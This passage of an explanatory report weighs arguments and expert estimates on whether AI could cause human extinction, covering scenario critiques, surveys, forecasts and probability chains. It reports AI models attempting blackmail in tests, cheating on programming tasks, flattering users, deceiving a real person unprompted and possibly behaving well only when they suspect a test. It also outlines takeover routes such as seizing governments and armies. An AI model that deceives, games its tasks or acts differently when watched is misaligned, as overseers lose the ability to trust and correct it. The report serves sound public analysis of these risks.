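AI research also has a physical limit, because experiments require computers. A reviewer of *AI 2027* in Inference magazine argues that AI companies are shorter on computing power for experiments than on programmers. *AI 2027* assumes that AI programmers better than any human would make research five times as fast. The reviewer estimates that they would make it between 20 percent faster and three times as fast.

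In spring 2026 the evidence seemed to favor the reviewer. The blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the *AI 2027* team's own estimate, the speedup in AI research due to AI was only 17 percent of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that point. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, which put this part of the scenario ahead of schedule. A doubling is still within the reviewer's range, so a shortage of computing power may be holding research back even as it accelerates.

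In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude was leading. The company estimated that the share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Narayanan responded that automating tasks is different from speeding up progress. Many companies already use AI to write nearly all their code, but they still need human engineers, and it is unclear how much better their software has become. The chart also showed nothing yet at the highest level of automation.

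Narayanan does take seriously the possibility of a closed loop in which AI systems improve themselves without people. In the September note, he wrote that this could break the balance that keeps people in control. He had already told a conference, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that his framework is correct "unless and until" something like this happens. The *AI 2027* team's November forecast implies that such a loop may come soon.

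Even then, faster research alone would not build factories. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often make together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world very soon afterwards. Progress in 2026 is strong evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the third, which physical and institutional delays count against.

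A delay also would not protect people by itself. The NESS, in *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), questions whether adding 20 years to the story would be much more reassuring, though it agrees that people need time to look for solutions. Twenty years would be enough to give most of the world's buildings cleaner air and faster disease detection, if governments paid for them.

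## Are the scenarios too vague to believe or test?

Buterin could propose defenses against the attack in *AI 2027* because the scenario describes one. Many warnings about extinction describe no attack at all. Critics make three different complaints about this literature:

- No mechanism: a warning names a terrible outcome without explaining how it would come about.
- Implausible mechanism: the explanation includes a step that is impossible or very unlikely.
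- No possible refutation: whatever AI systems do, people who expect extinction can say that it fits their view.

The complaints pull in different directions. Adding detail supplies a missing mechanism, but it also gives critics more steps to doubt.

### Warnings that don't explain how

Freethink published *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, an essay by a professor of AI, in the week of the 2023 statement on extinction. The professor knew and respected many of the signatories but complained that they had given "no tangible scenario." The Center for AI Safety's website listed eight broad kinds of risk, including manipulation of the news and support for oppressive governments, but only the use of AI as a weapon had an obvious connection to mass death. The professor argued that anyone who thinks the other seven could cause human extinction has to explain how, because extinction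 is "a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations."

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticizes AI companies, said in a 2023 interview in the Taipei Times that he was not very concerned about extinction "because the scenarios are not that concrete." But in his essay *p(doom)*, from the same year, he warned against relying on this argument. He could not construct a realistic extinction scenario himself, but people had once been unable to imagine airplanes or nuclear weapons. He worried more about a disaster that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population, about 80 million people, and could think of many ways that could happen.

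Marcus was harsher three years later. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned in a widely read post that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that even if a superintelligence wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would kill the whole species. He said he had never seen anyone in Coxon's camp do this with "nuance and sophistication." He called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt he had seen, but found its account of the extinction weak.

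The complaint that nobody gives a mechanism was a fair criticism of the one-sentence statement of 2023, but it no longer applies to the literature as a whole, since several authors have now described a scenario from start to finish. Marcus's recent criticism is really that the mechanism is unconvincing. He thinks these writers know nothing about war, and he has a point. Kokotajlo has conceded that a real conflict would be messier than the one in *AI 2027*.

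The warnings that reach the most people are still vague. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized it for offering no proof or specific examples. But Forlini mainly wanted evidence of wrongdoing and something to do about it, such as projects that governments could shut down, emails in which executives ignored a warning, or proposals for new laws. An extinction scenario, however detailed, would supply none of these, and proof that a company had been reckless would not explain how an AI could kill everyone.

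The scholars Dubber and Lazar make this complaint too, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). They say that AI safety researchers mostly show that a catastrophe is conceivable, which doesn't help anyone decide what to do. For example, they say, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that a misaligned AI's goals could clash with human interests but never specify how the AI would turn that clash into large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar fear that readers will conclude they can wait for clearer signs.

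Dubber and Lazar propose a more concrete danger: armed forces might build AI agents that carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and then lose control of them. This wouldn't take a superintelligence, but it wouldn't cause extinction either. The mechanism is more believable partly because they chose a much smaller outcome. Their definition of a catastrophe begins at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people.

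Writers also have practical reasons to stay vague. A concrete story about the future is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and a specialist who finds the error may dismiss everything else.

### The dispute over microscopic machines

Specialists have made this kind of criticism of Yudkowsky's best-known example of a sudden extinction. In it, an AI invents "diamondoid bacteria," his name for microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same time.

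According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, "diamondoid bacteria" sounds like a technical term, but a search of the scholarly literature finds no uses of it, and Yudkowsky seems to have coined it in 2021. The idea did have real research behind it. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build a tiny factory that could assemble objects atom by atom, including copies of itself. It planned to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

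Nearly everyone in the collaboration worked on theory, using computer simulations to study whether a tool could place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In an early simulation, the tool failed at least four times out of five. A later paper reported that one design worked every time, which titotal found surprising.

The only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months with only a few blurry images of the surface. Without clear images, nobody could check whether an atom had landed in the right place. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing even a few carbon atoms where it wanted them.

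Titotal concludes that theorists easily miss practical problems of this kind. A superintelligence would be a much better theorist, but it might still discover some obstacles only through experiments, which take equipment and time. The history is therefore a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI invents such machines almost overnight, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, but it is weak evidence about what is ultimately possible. The project was short of money, and titotal considers it honest research that someone might revive.

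Yudkowsky offered the machines as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and probably something better. But they can't serve as a lower bound if nobody knows whether they would work.

Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts are a good reason to trust his confidence less, but they don't refute his argument. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, for the Guardian, points out that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010," but accepts that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* draws attention to the weak parts of his record because newcomers to the community around these ideas tended not to know about them.

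Defenders of the example often say that it was only an illustration and that an AI would find some other way. This can frustrate critics who ask for a mechanism, because they get a story instead and are then told that its flaws don't matter.

### Predicting a loss without predicting the moves

The main defense of this position is Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with losing to the chess program Stockfish. A player who could always foresee Stockfish's moves could play just as well, so people's inability to describe an AI's winning plan doesn't show that it has none.

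In chess, though, the prediction rests on a long record of games. Rating systems turn past results into an expected score, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as one half. A player rated d points below the opponent can expect to score, per game:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. Nobody can make this calculation for humanity against a superintelligence, because there are no past games from which to estimate the ratings. Tests of hacking or persuasion give some evidence, but each covers only a small part of the contest.

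Chess players also start with equal pieces. A champion who started without a queen could well lose to a good amateur. An AI would begin on computers that people own and power, while people would hold the factories, the land and the weapons. The chess comparison assumes that greater intelligence could overcome this handicap, which critics dispute. The comparison works better for the later part of *AI 2027*, where people have already given the AI most of their advantages.

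Chess also has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. The real world allows moves that nobody has thought of, which probably favors the more intelligent side. But it also has hidden obstacles, like the ones Moriarty's team met, and chance can ruin a good plan. More intelligence doesn't always help. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't beat a competent adult, because the game ends in a draw when neither player makes a mistake.

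The comparison is still a good reply to someone who insists on a complete plan before taking the danger seriously, but it gives no reason to be nearly certain that people would lose. Even if defeat were certain, it would not have to mean extinction, since a chess game usually ends with many of the loser's pieces still on the board.

### The cost of added detail

A scenario can also contain too much detail. Each new detail is one more thing that has to come true, so a story can never be more probable than a vaguer version of itself. The numbers in this example are invented:

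| Claim | Chance of the added detail, given everything above it | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI kills everyone | | 10% |
| It uses a disease | 40% | 4% |
| It has already gained control of governments | 50% | 2% |
| An American company built it | 60% | 1.2% |
| All this happens before 2032 | 30% | 0.36% |

None of the details is far-fetched, but the full story has only about one chance in 280 of coming true.

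Many readers would nonetheless find the full story more likely than the bare claim. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its question required both events. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

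The extinction scenarios give many specific causes for their endings. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo, a divided committee and a race with China make the ending easier to believe, but each of them also makes that exact story less probable. Readers who find a scenario gripping should therefore be careful not to treat that feeling as evidence that it is likely.

Critics can make the opposite mistake. In the example, proving that the full story could never happen would lower the chance of extinction only from 10 percent to about 9.7 percent. Ruling out every story that involves a disease would lower it to about 6 percent. Criticism has the most effect when it applies to a step that many scenarios share, such as the need for machines that can replace human workers.

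This argument protects the general claim only up to a point. If critics showed that every known route was very unlikely, anyone who still held to the 10 percent would have to attribute most of it to routes that nobody has thought of. As Marcus says, failing to imagine something is a poor reason to rule it out, but it also gives little support for a probability that high.

### Could a detailed scenario help an attacker?

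Some authors leave out details on purpose, because a scenario realistic enough to satisfy a weapons expert might also help someone who wanted to use a weapon. Dubber and Lazar faced a similar problem with their example of an automated cyberattack, so they added a footnote that discourages independent researchers from using it as a guide.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking an argument. If someone says "I know how it could be done, but it would be dangerous to tell you," outsiders can't tell whether the speaker really knows. As a compromise, independent experts could examine the details privately and publish only their judgment. Readers would still have to trust the experts, but not the person making the claim.

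Writers could openly discuss much of the missing detail without helping an attacker. Critics want to know why governments would give an AI control of armies, why nobody would act on warnings, and how the AI would keep running after the workers had died. The dangerous details are mainly technical descriptions of weapons, which matter least in scenarios where the AI controls the world before it kills anyone.

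### Can any evidence count against the claim?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and fiction, including the whole of the Sable story, and never states a theory that data could refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu chose to respond to the book because they consider it the closest thing to a standard case for extinction. They have a stake in the dispute, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, they say, think its work will destroy the world.

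They want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can check it before it is too late. They admit that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they call a theory that predicts nothing until a superintelligence exists "functionally unfalsifiable."

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems. In the book's online material, they list cases of AI models that attempted blackmail in tests, cheated on programming tasks, flattered users excessively or encouraged delusions. They argue that one would expect such behavior if training gives AI systems alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behavior is rare and human-like, since people also cheat, flatter and blackmail.

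This answer is less reassuring than it sounds. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people's goals differ too, and that a superintelligent human with selfish goals might also be a disaster. Whether a model would still cheat with much more power matters more than whether it cheats in a human or an alien way.

The essay makes a stronger objection to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI's good behavior. They say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say something similar about anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. A theory is not being tested fairly if bad behavior counts for it and good behavior never counts against it.

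Friendly behavior is real evidence about a model, but it is weaker evidence than the same behavior from a coworker. People know from thousands of years of experience with each other that hardly anyone poisons their coworkers, but they have only a few years of experience with advanced AI systems. In some experiments, models that seemed friendly resorted to blackmail.

Barnett and colleagues also seem to contradict themselves. They say the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If this counts against the theory, the theory is at least partly testable. They could reply that the theory does make predictions, but that Yudkowsky and Soares explain away the failures. That would be a criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares argue, and it would leave open whether other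 people could test the same ideas properly.

Defenders respond that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so their absence today proves little. Another reader of the essay complained that when researchers produce dangerous behavior in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Defenders add that if an optimistic theory and a pessimistic one predict the same thing about today's systems, observing those systems can't show which is right, so the optimistic theory is just as untested as the pessimistic one.

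The optimists also make predictions about systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls the destruction of humanity by AI "very unlikely and speculative" and doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

Two engineers might disagree about whether a bridge that has carried only cars could carry a train. Sending more cars across wouldn't settle the argument, but the engineers could measure how much the bridge bends as the loads get heavier. An engineer who predicted a collapse whatever the measurements showed would deserve little attention. The lack of a final test doesn't make a prediction false or excuse ignoring the partial tests. It should mainly make people less confident, especially anyone who is nearly certain.

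*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the essay, agrees that a credible theory needs support from evidence about earlier systems. This does not make its author much less worried, because researchers in a young field can be expected to argue in different ways. But the author is wary of assigning high probabilities to doom.

The essay's other main argument is that people will likely get more than one chance to correct faults in AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before an AI can kill everyone and a time after, and say that whatever developers learn in the first period has to work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues see a continuum instead. Microsoft, for instance, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people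 can find and correct faults, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

This argument depends partly on how quickly AI systems pass through the observable middle stage, and partly on whether their faults are visible then. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip example, it therefore works better for careless mistakes than for deliberate deception.

### Mapping the steps

Some researchers have tried to give more detail than a one-sentence warning but less than a full story. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* repeats Dubber and Lazar's complaint about vagueness and proposes to map each risk as a series of steps. It covers six kinds of catastrophe: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between countries.

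For each kind of risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence. If someone misuses AI to make a weapon, for example, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A flowchart shows the steps between them, and readers can ask at each step what would interrupt the process. Chin also compares the risk with something similar that has already happened.

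A map of this kind leaves out the names, dates and characters that make a story less probable without making it more informative. It also lets critics say exactly which step they doubt. But each arrow on the flowchart still needs evidence, and Chin doesn't estimate their probabilities. The paper also counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, so a complete chart can stop far short of extinction. RAND's study directly examined whether anyone would survive, but for only three routes.

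Simple chains also describe some disasters poorly. The paper acknowledges that in complex, tightly linked systems, several small failures can combine unexpectedly, even when each part seems to be working. A list of steps can easily miss such combinations.

Others have tried to put numbers on the risk. Aryeh Englander, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, described one method in a comment on Marcus's *p(doom)*. It starts with the decision that depends on the estimate. In an invented example, a government would pay for a safety program if the risk were above 1 percent, and all plausible estimates lie between 3 and 40 percent. The government can then fund the program without settling on an exact figure. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, researchers break the question into smaller ones and give each to the relevant specialists, such as economists.

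This is a sensible way to use expert knowledge, and no one person has to understand everything from machine learning to epidemics. It also takes a lot of work. Englander and his colleagues wrote 147 pages just to set out how the questions fit together, and their analysis was still incomplete when they published it. Englander warned that it is hard to know whether such an analysis has left out something important.

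### What would change people's minds?

Several people in the debate have said, or at least implied, what evidence would move them. Some of it would make critics more worried:

- Barnett and colleagues want a theory of misalignment that correctly predicts how existing systems behave, or specific evidence that these systems are hiding hostile motives. Their case for gradual improvement would also fail if an AI went almost instantly from easy to control to impossible to stop.
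- Marcus wants a careful explanation of how a superintelligence with a motive to kill would wipe out the whole species.
- Narayanan thinks his view of AI as a normal technology holds unless AI systems begin to improve themselves without people.

Other evidence would reassure people who are worried:

- Kokotajlo and his co-authors would be more optimistic if people could still read the reasoning of the most advanced AIs.
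- Carlsmith would have less reason to worry if developers could train capable planners that never even considered seeking power.

It is harder to say what would reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. They give little weight to a model being friendly in conversation, so the evidence would probably have to come from its internal workings rather than its output.

The July 2026 incident shows how hard it can be to agree on what a result means. Mythos 5 deceived a real person without being told to, which is roughly what a pessimist would expect. Newer models from the same company behaved much better, which fits the view that developers find and correct faults. But the newer models were also more likely to suspect a test, so a pessimist can say that they had only learned to behave when they suspected one.

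A better test would separate these explanations. Researchers could check whether bad behavior keeps declining as models become more capable, in situations where the models detect no sign of being watched. If it did, a risky prediction by the optimists would have come true, whereas an improvement that disappeared in those situations would fulfill a risky prediction by the pessimists. This test is getting harder to run as models get better at recognizing tests, and it would cover only the early part of the argument, about what goals AI systems have. It could not show whether an AI that sought power would be able to take it.

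## How likely do experts think extinction is?

Experts can offer only personal estimates of the danger. These range from less than one in 10,000 to near certainty, and most of the best-known ones are not specifically about extinction.

### The September 2026 warnings

Jacob Coxon announced on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a widely read warning, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade."

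Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low (Maxwell 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*), so his estimate is about systems that nobody has built yet. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that senior employees are generally the most worried.

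These replies are good evidence for what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs, but weaker evidence that the beliefs are correct. VandeHei and Allen argue that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Such people probably know better than outsiders how fast AI is improving, but that gives them no special knowledge of whether anyone would survive an attack.

Critics said that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful and raise their valuations. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon answered that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. This convincingly answers the charge that he was after money, but it doesn't address the motives of the colleagues who stayed, and he could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

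Politicians reacted within days. Huamani (2026) reported in *Gambling with our lives* that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation.

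Jan Leike had left OpenAI with a similar warning in May 2024, but his post drew only 6.1 million views, a small fraction of the number Coxon's drew. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that Coxon's timing was better, because many Americans had since turned against the industry's data centers. Lichtenberg also describes the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his warning.

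Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent more about AI acting by itself. People can also be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely.

### What do the individual estimates refer to?

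People often call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Axios and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) have collected many of these figures, mostly without a date or a definition.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Under 0.01% | "Doom", undefined | No date |
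| Vitalik Buterin | 10% | "Doom", undefined | No date |
| Joseph Carlsmith | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Catastrophe | No date |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", undefined | No date |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | Catastrophe | No date |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe for civilization | No date |
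| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom"; his book predicts extinction | No date |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% or 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | No date |

Hubinger's figure is the only one here that specifies both extinction and a date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Amodei on the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A disaster could fit that description and still leave billions of people alive.

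The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A risk of 10 percent in every decade would add up to about 65 percent over a century, so two people who both say "10 percent" without giving a date may disagree greatly.

The collected figures also change as people copy them. Yampolskiy's estimate is 99.9 percent in one list and 99.99 percent in the other, and the second figure makes survival ten times less likely. Growiec and Prettner give Hinton's estimate as about 50 percent, not 10 to 20. Axios reports that Hinton warned CNN against taking any of these numbers too seriously, saying, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess."

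### What do surveys of researchers show?

Famous people's estimates are a poor guide to what most researchers think, since journalists are more likely to repeat an extreme number. Surveys put the same question to many people. In late 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They randomly gave each person one of three questions about extinction:

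- 1,321 people estimated the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent.
- 661 people estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median was 10 percent.
- 655 people answered the first question with a limit of 100 years. The median was 5 percent.

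The second question should have produced the lower number, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered each question, so some of the difference may be due to chance. But the difference also fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people judge an event more likely when the question names a cause.

All three questions count disempowerment as well as extinction, so the chance these researchers would give to extinction alone can be no higher than their answers. People often leave this out. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, reports the average answer to the third question, 14.4 percent, as an "extinction risk". The average is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

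Marks said that concern rises with seniority at AI companies. Grace and colleagues asked everyone in their survey a related question and found that seniority made little difference. Marks may still be right about the companies, whose staff are a small and unusual part of the field.

A survey by University College London asked AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", and only about 3 percent of 3,718 answers named existential risk, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and misinformation were all more common answers. Karanam presents this as a correction to media hype. The result is compatible with the previous survey, because someone can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about harm that is already happening.

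The choice of participants can change the result more than the wording does. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" for the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Their median answer was 25 percent, five times that of the researchers in 2023, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. People who think the risk is tiny seldom work on reducing it, and one critic complained that the organizers had mostly invited people who shared their outlook. Even in this group, one participant put the probability of extinction itself below 10 percent and considered disempowerment a much greater danger.

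Before a public event on AI risk, an audience at Harvard gave a still higher average estimate, 50.5 percent, on a question very close to the first one in the 2023 survey (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)).

### What do forecasting tournaments show?

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about politics and economics. In a 2022 tournament, 88 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 0.38 percent, Grace and colleagues report. AI experts gave 3 percent, and general specialists in existential risk gave 4.75 percent. These figures are more useful here than most of the others because the question was about extinction by a specific date.

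The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Accuracy on the short-term questions also had no clear relationship to forecasters' views on long-term risk, so the results don't show whether the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk is more credible than the experts'.

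Forecasters have little incentive to predict extinction accurately. In March 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that. Growiec and Prettner relay a warning that such predictions are probably too optimistic, because forecasters who underestimate the risk can't be marked down for it if everyone dies.

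The newest results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of all people die within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, but still far from extinction. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

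| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The probability of extinction must be lower than these figures, since extinction would almost certainly involve a catastrophe of this size and most such catastrophes would leave survivors. The median expert's answer therefore implies a less than 1 percent chance of extinction by 2030, even with rapid progress. Hubinger's estimate covers several more years but is still much higher than this panel's answers suggest.

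The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A low threshold for catastrophe also helps explain why the 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing one within five years.

### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith's estimate is unusual because it comes with a calculation. He gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, then multiplied them:

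P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" gave about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022, he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

Small disagreements about the steps can produce a large one about the total. In this example with invented numbers, three people differ by only 10 points from one column to the next:

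| Premise, given all the earlier ones | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that plans and could gain power | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do great damage | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
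| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| All six | 1.8% | 5.4% | 13.6% |

Cleo's total is nearly eight times Ana's, although few people could say confidently whether any one step has a 50 or 60 percent chance.

None of the totals is an estimate of how likely extinction is. Ben could get one by replacing his sixth figure with Greenblatt's guess that about a quarter of AI takeovers would kill everyone, which would lower his total from 5.4 to 1.7 percent.

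Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable" and warns that he is assigning subjective probabilities to imprecise claims. For example, two people who expect the same future might assign different probabilities to premise 3 because they disagree about what "much harder" means.

Ben could also easily forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. By step 5, he has to imagine a world where misaligned systems have already done great damage, and where developers may be worse at regaining control than the ones he knows. If he pictures today's world instead, his estimate will probably be too low.

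Someone could also list the conditions for avoiding catastrophe. Suppose there are four, such as noticing the danger in time and agreeing to slow down, and each has an 80 percent chance of being met given the ones before it. Multiplying them gives a 41 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 59 percent chance of catastrophe. A careful person's estimates should agree whether they list the conditions for catastrophe or for avoiding it, but a long list tends to make the final outcome look unlikely. Working through both lists is a good way to notice this.

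The calculation covers only one kind of danger, too. Growiec and Prettner add a second route, in which an AI takes over with good goals but later goes wrong and nobody can correct it:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ that an initially aligned AI can't be corrected later. If all four are 50 percent, the route through initial misalignment contributes 12.5 percent and the route through failed correction 6.25, for a total of about 19 percent. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, but puts takeover and initial misalignment at only 30 percent each, gets almost the same total if p₄ stays at 50 percent.

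These two people have nearly the same p(doom) but disagree about what is likely to go wrong. The first might learn a lot from evidence about whether such AI is possible, but the second already assumes that it is. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for these four probabilities separately. A calculation like Carlsmith's is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling on a number.

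### Does an estimate depend on one pathway?

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in one of the surveys by Grace's team and later regretted it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. The survey does show that, but readers can't tell from an answer of 5 percent whether the respondent was thinking of a disease, a robot army, gradual disempowerment or no particular mechanism.

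The earlier *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Of the 135 researchers who received it, 75 replied. Individual researchers clearly thought some scenarios likelier than others, but on average they rated all the scenarios roughly equally likely.

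Proving one scenario impossible would therefore lower the group's overall estimate only modestly, though it could greatly lower the estimate of someone who had put most of their probability on that scenario. The even split is also a reason to trust the overall estimates less, because people who agree that a catastrophe is fairly likely often disagree about why.

Carlsmith's estimate doesn't depend on any particular weapon, since an AI could disempower people in many ways. So strong evidence that AIs won't seek power would lower his estimate much more than proof that an engineered disease could never kill everyone.
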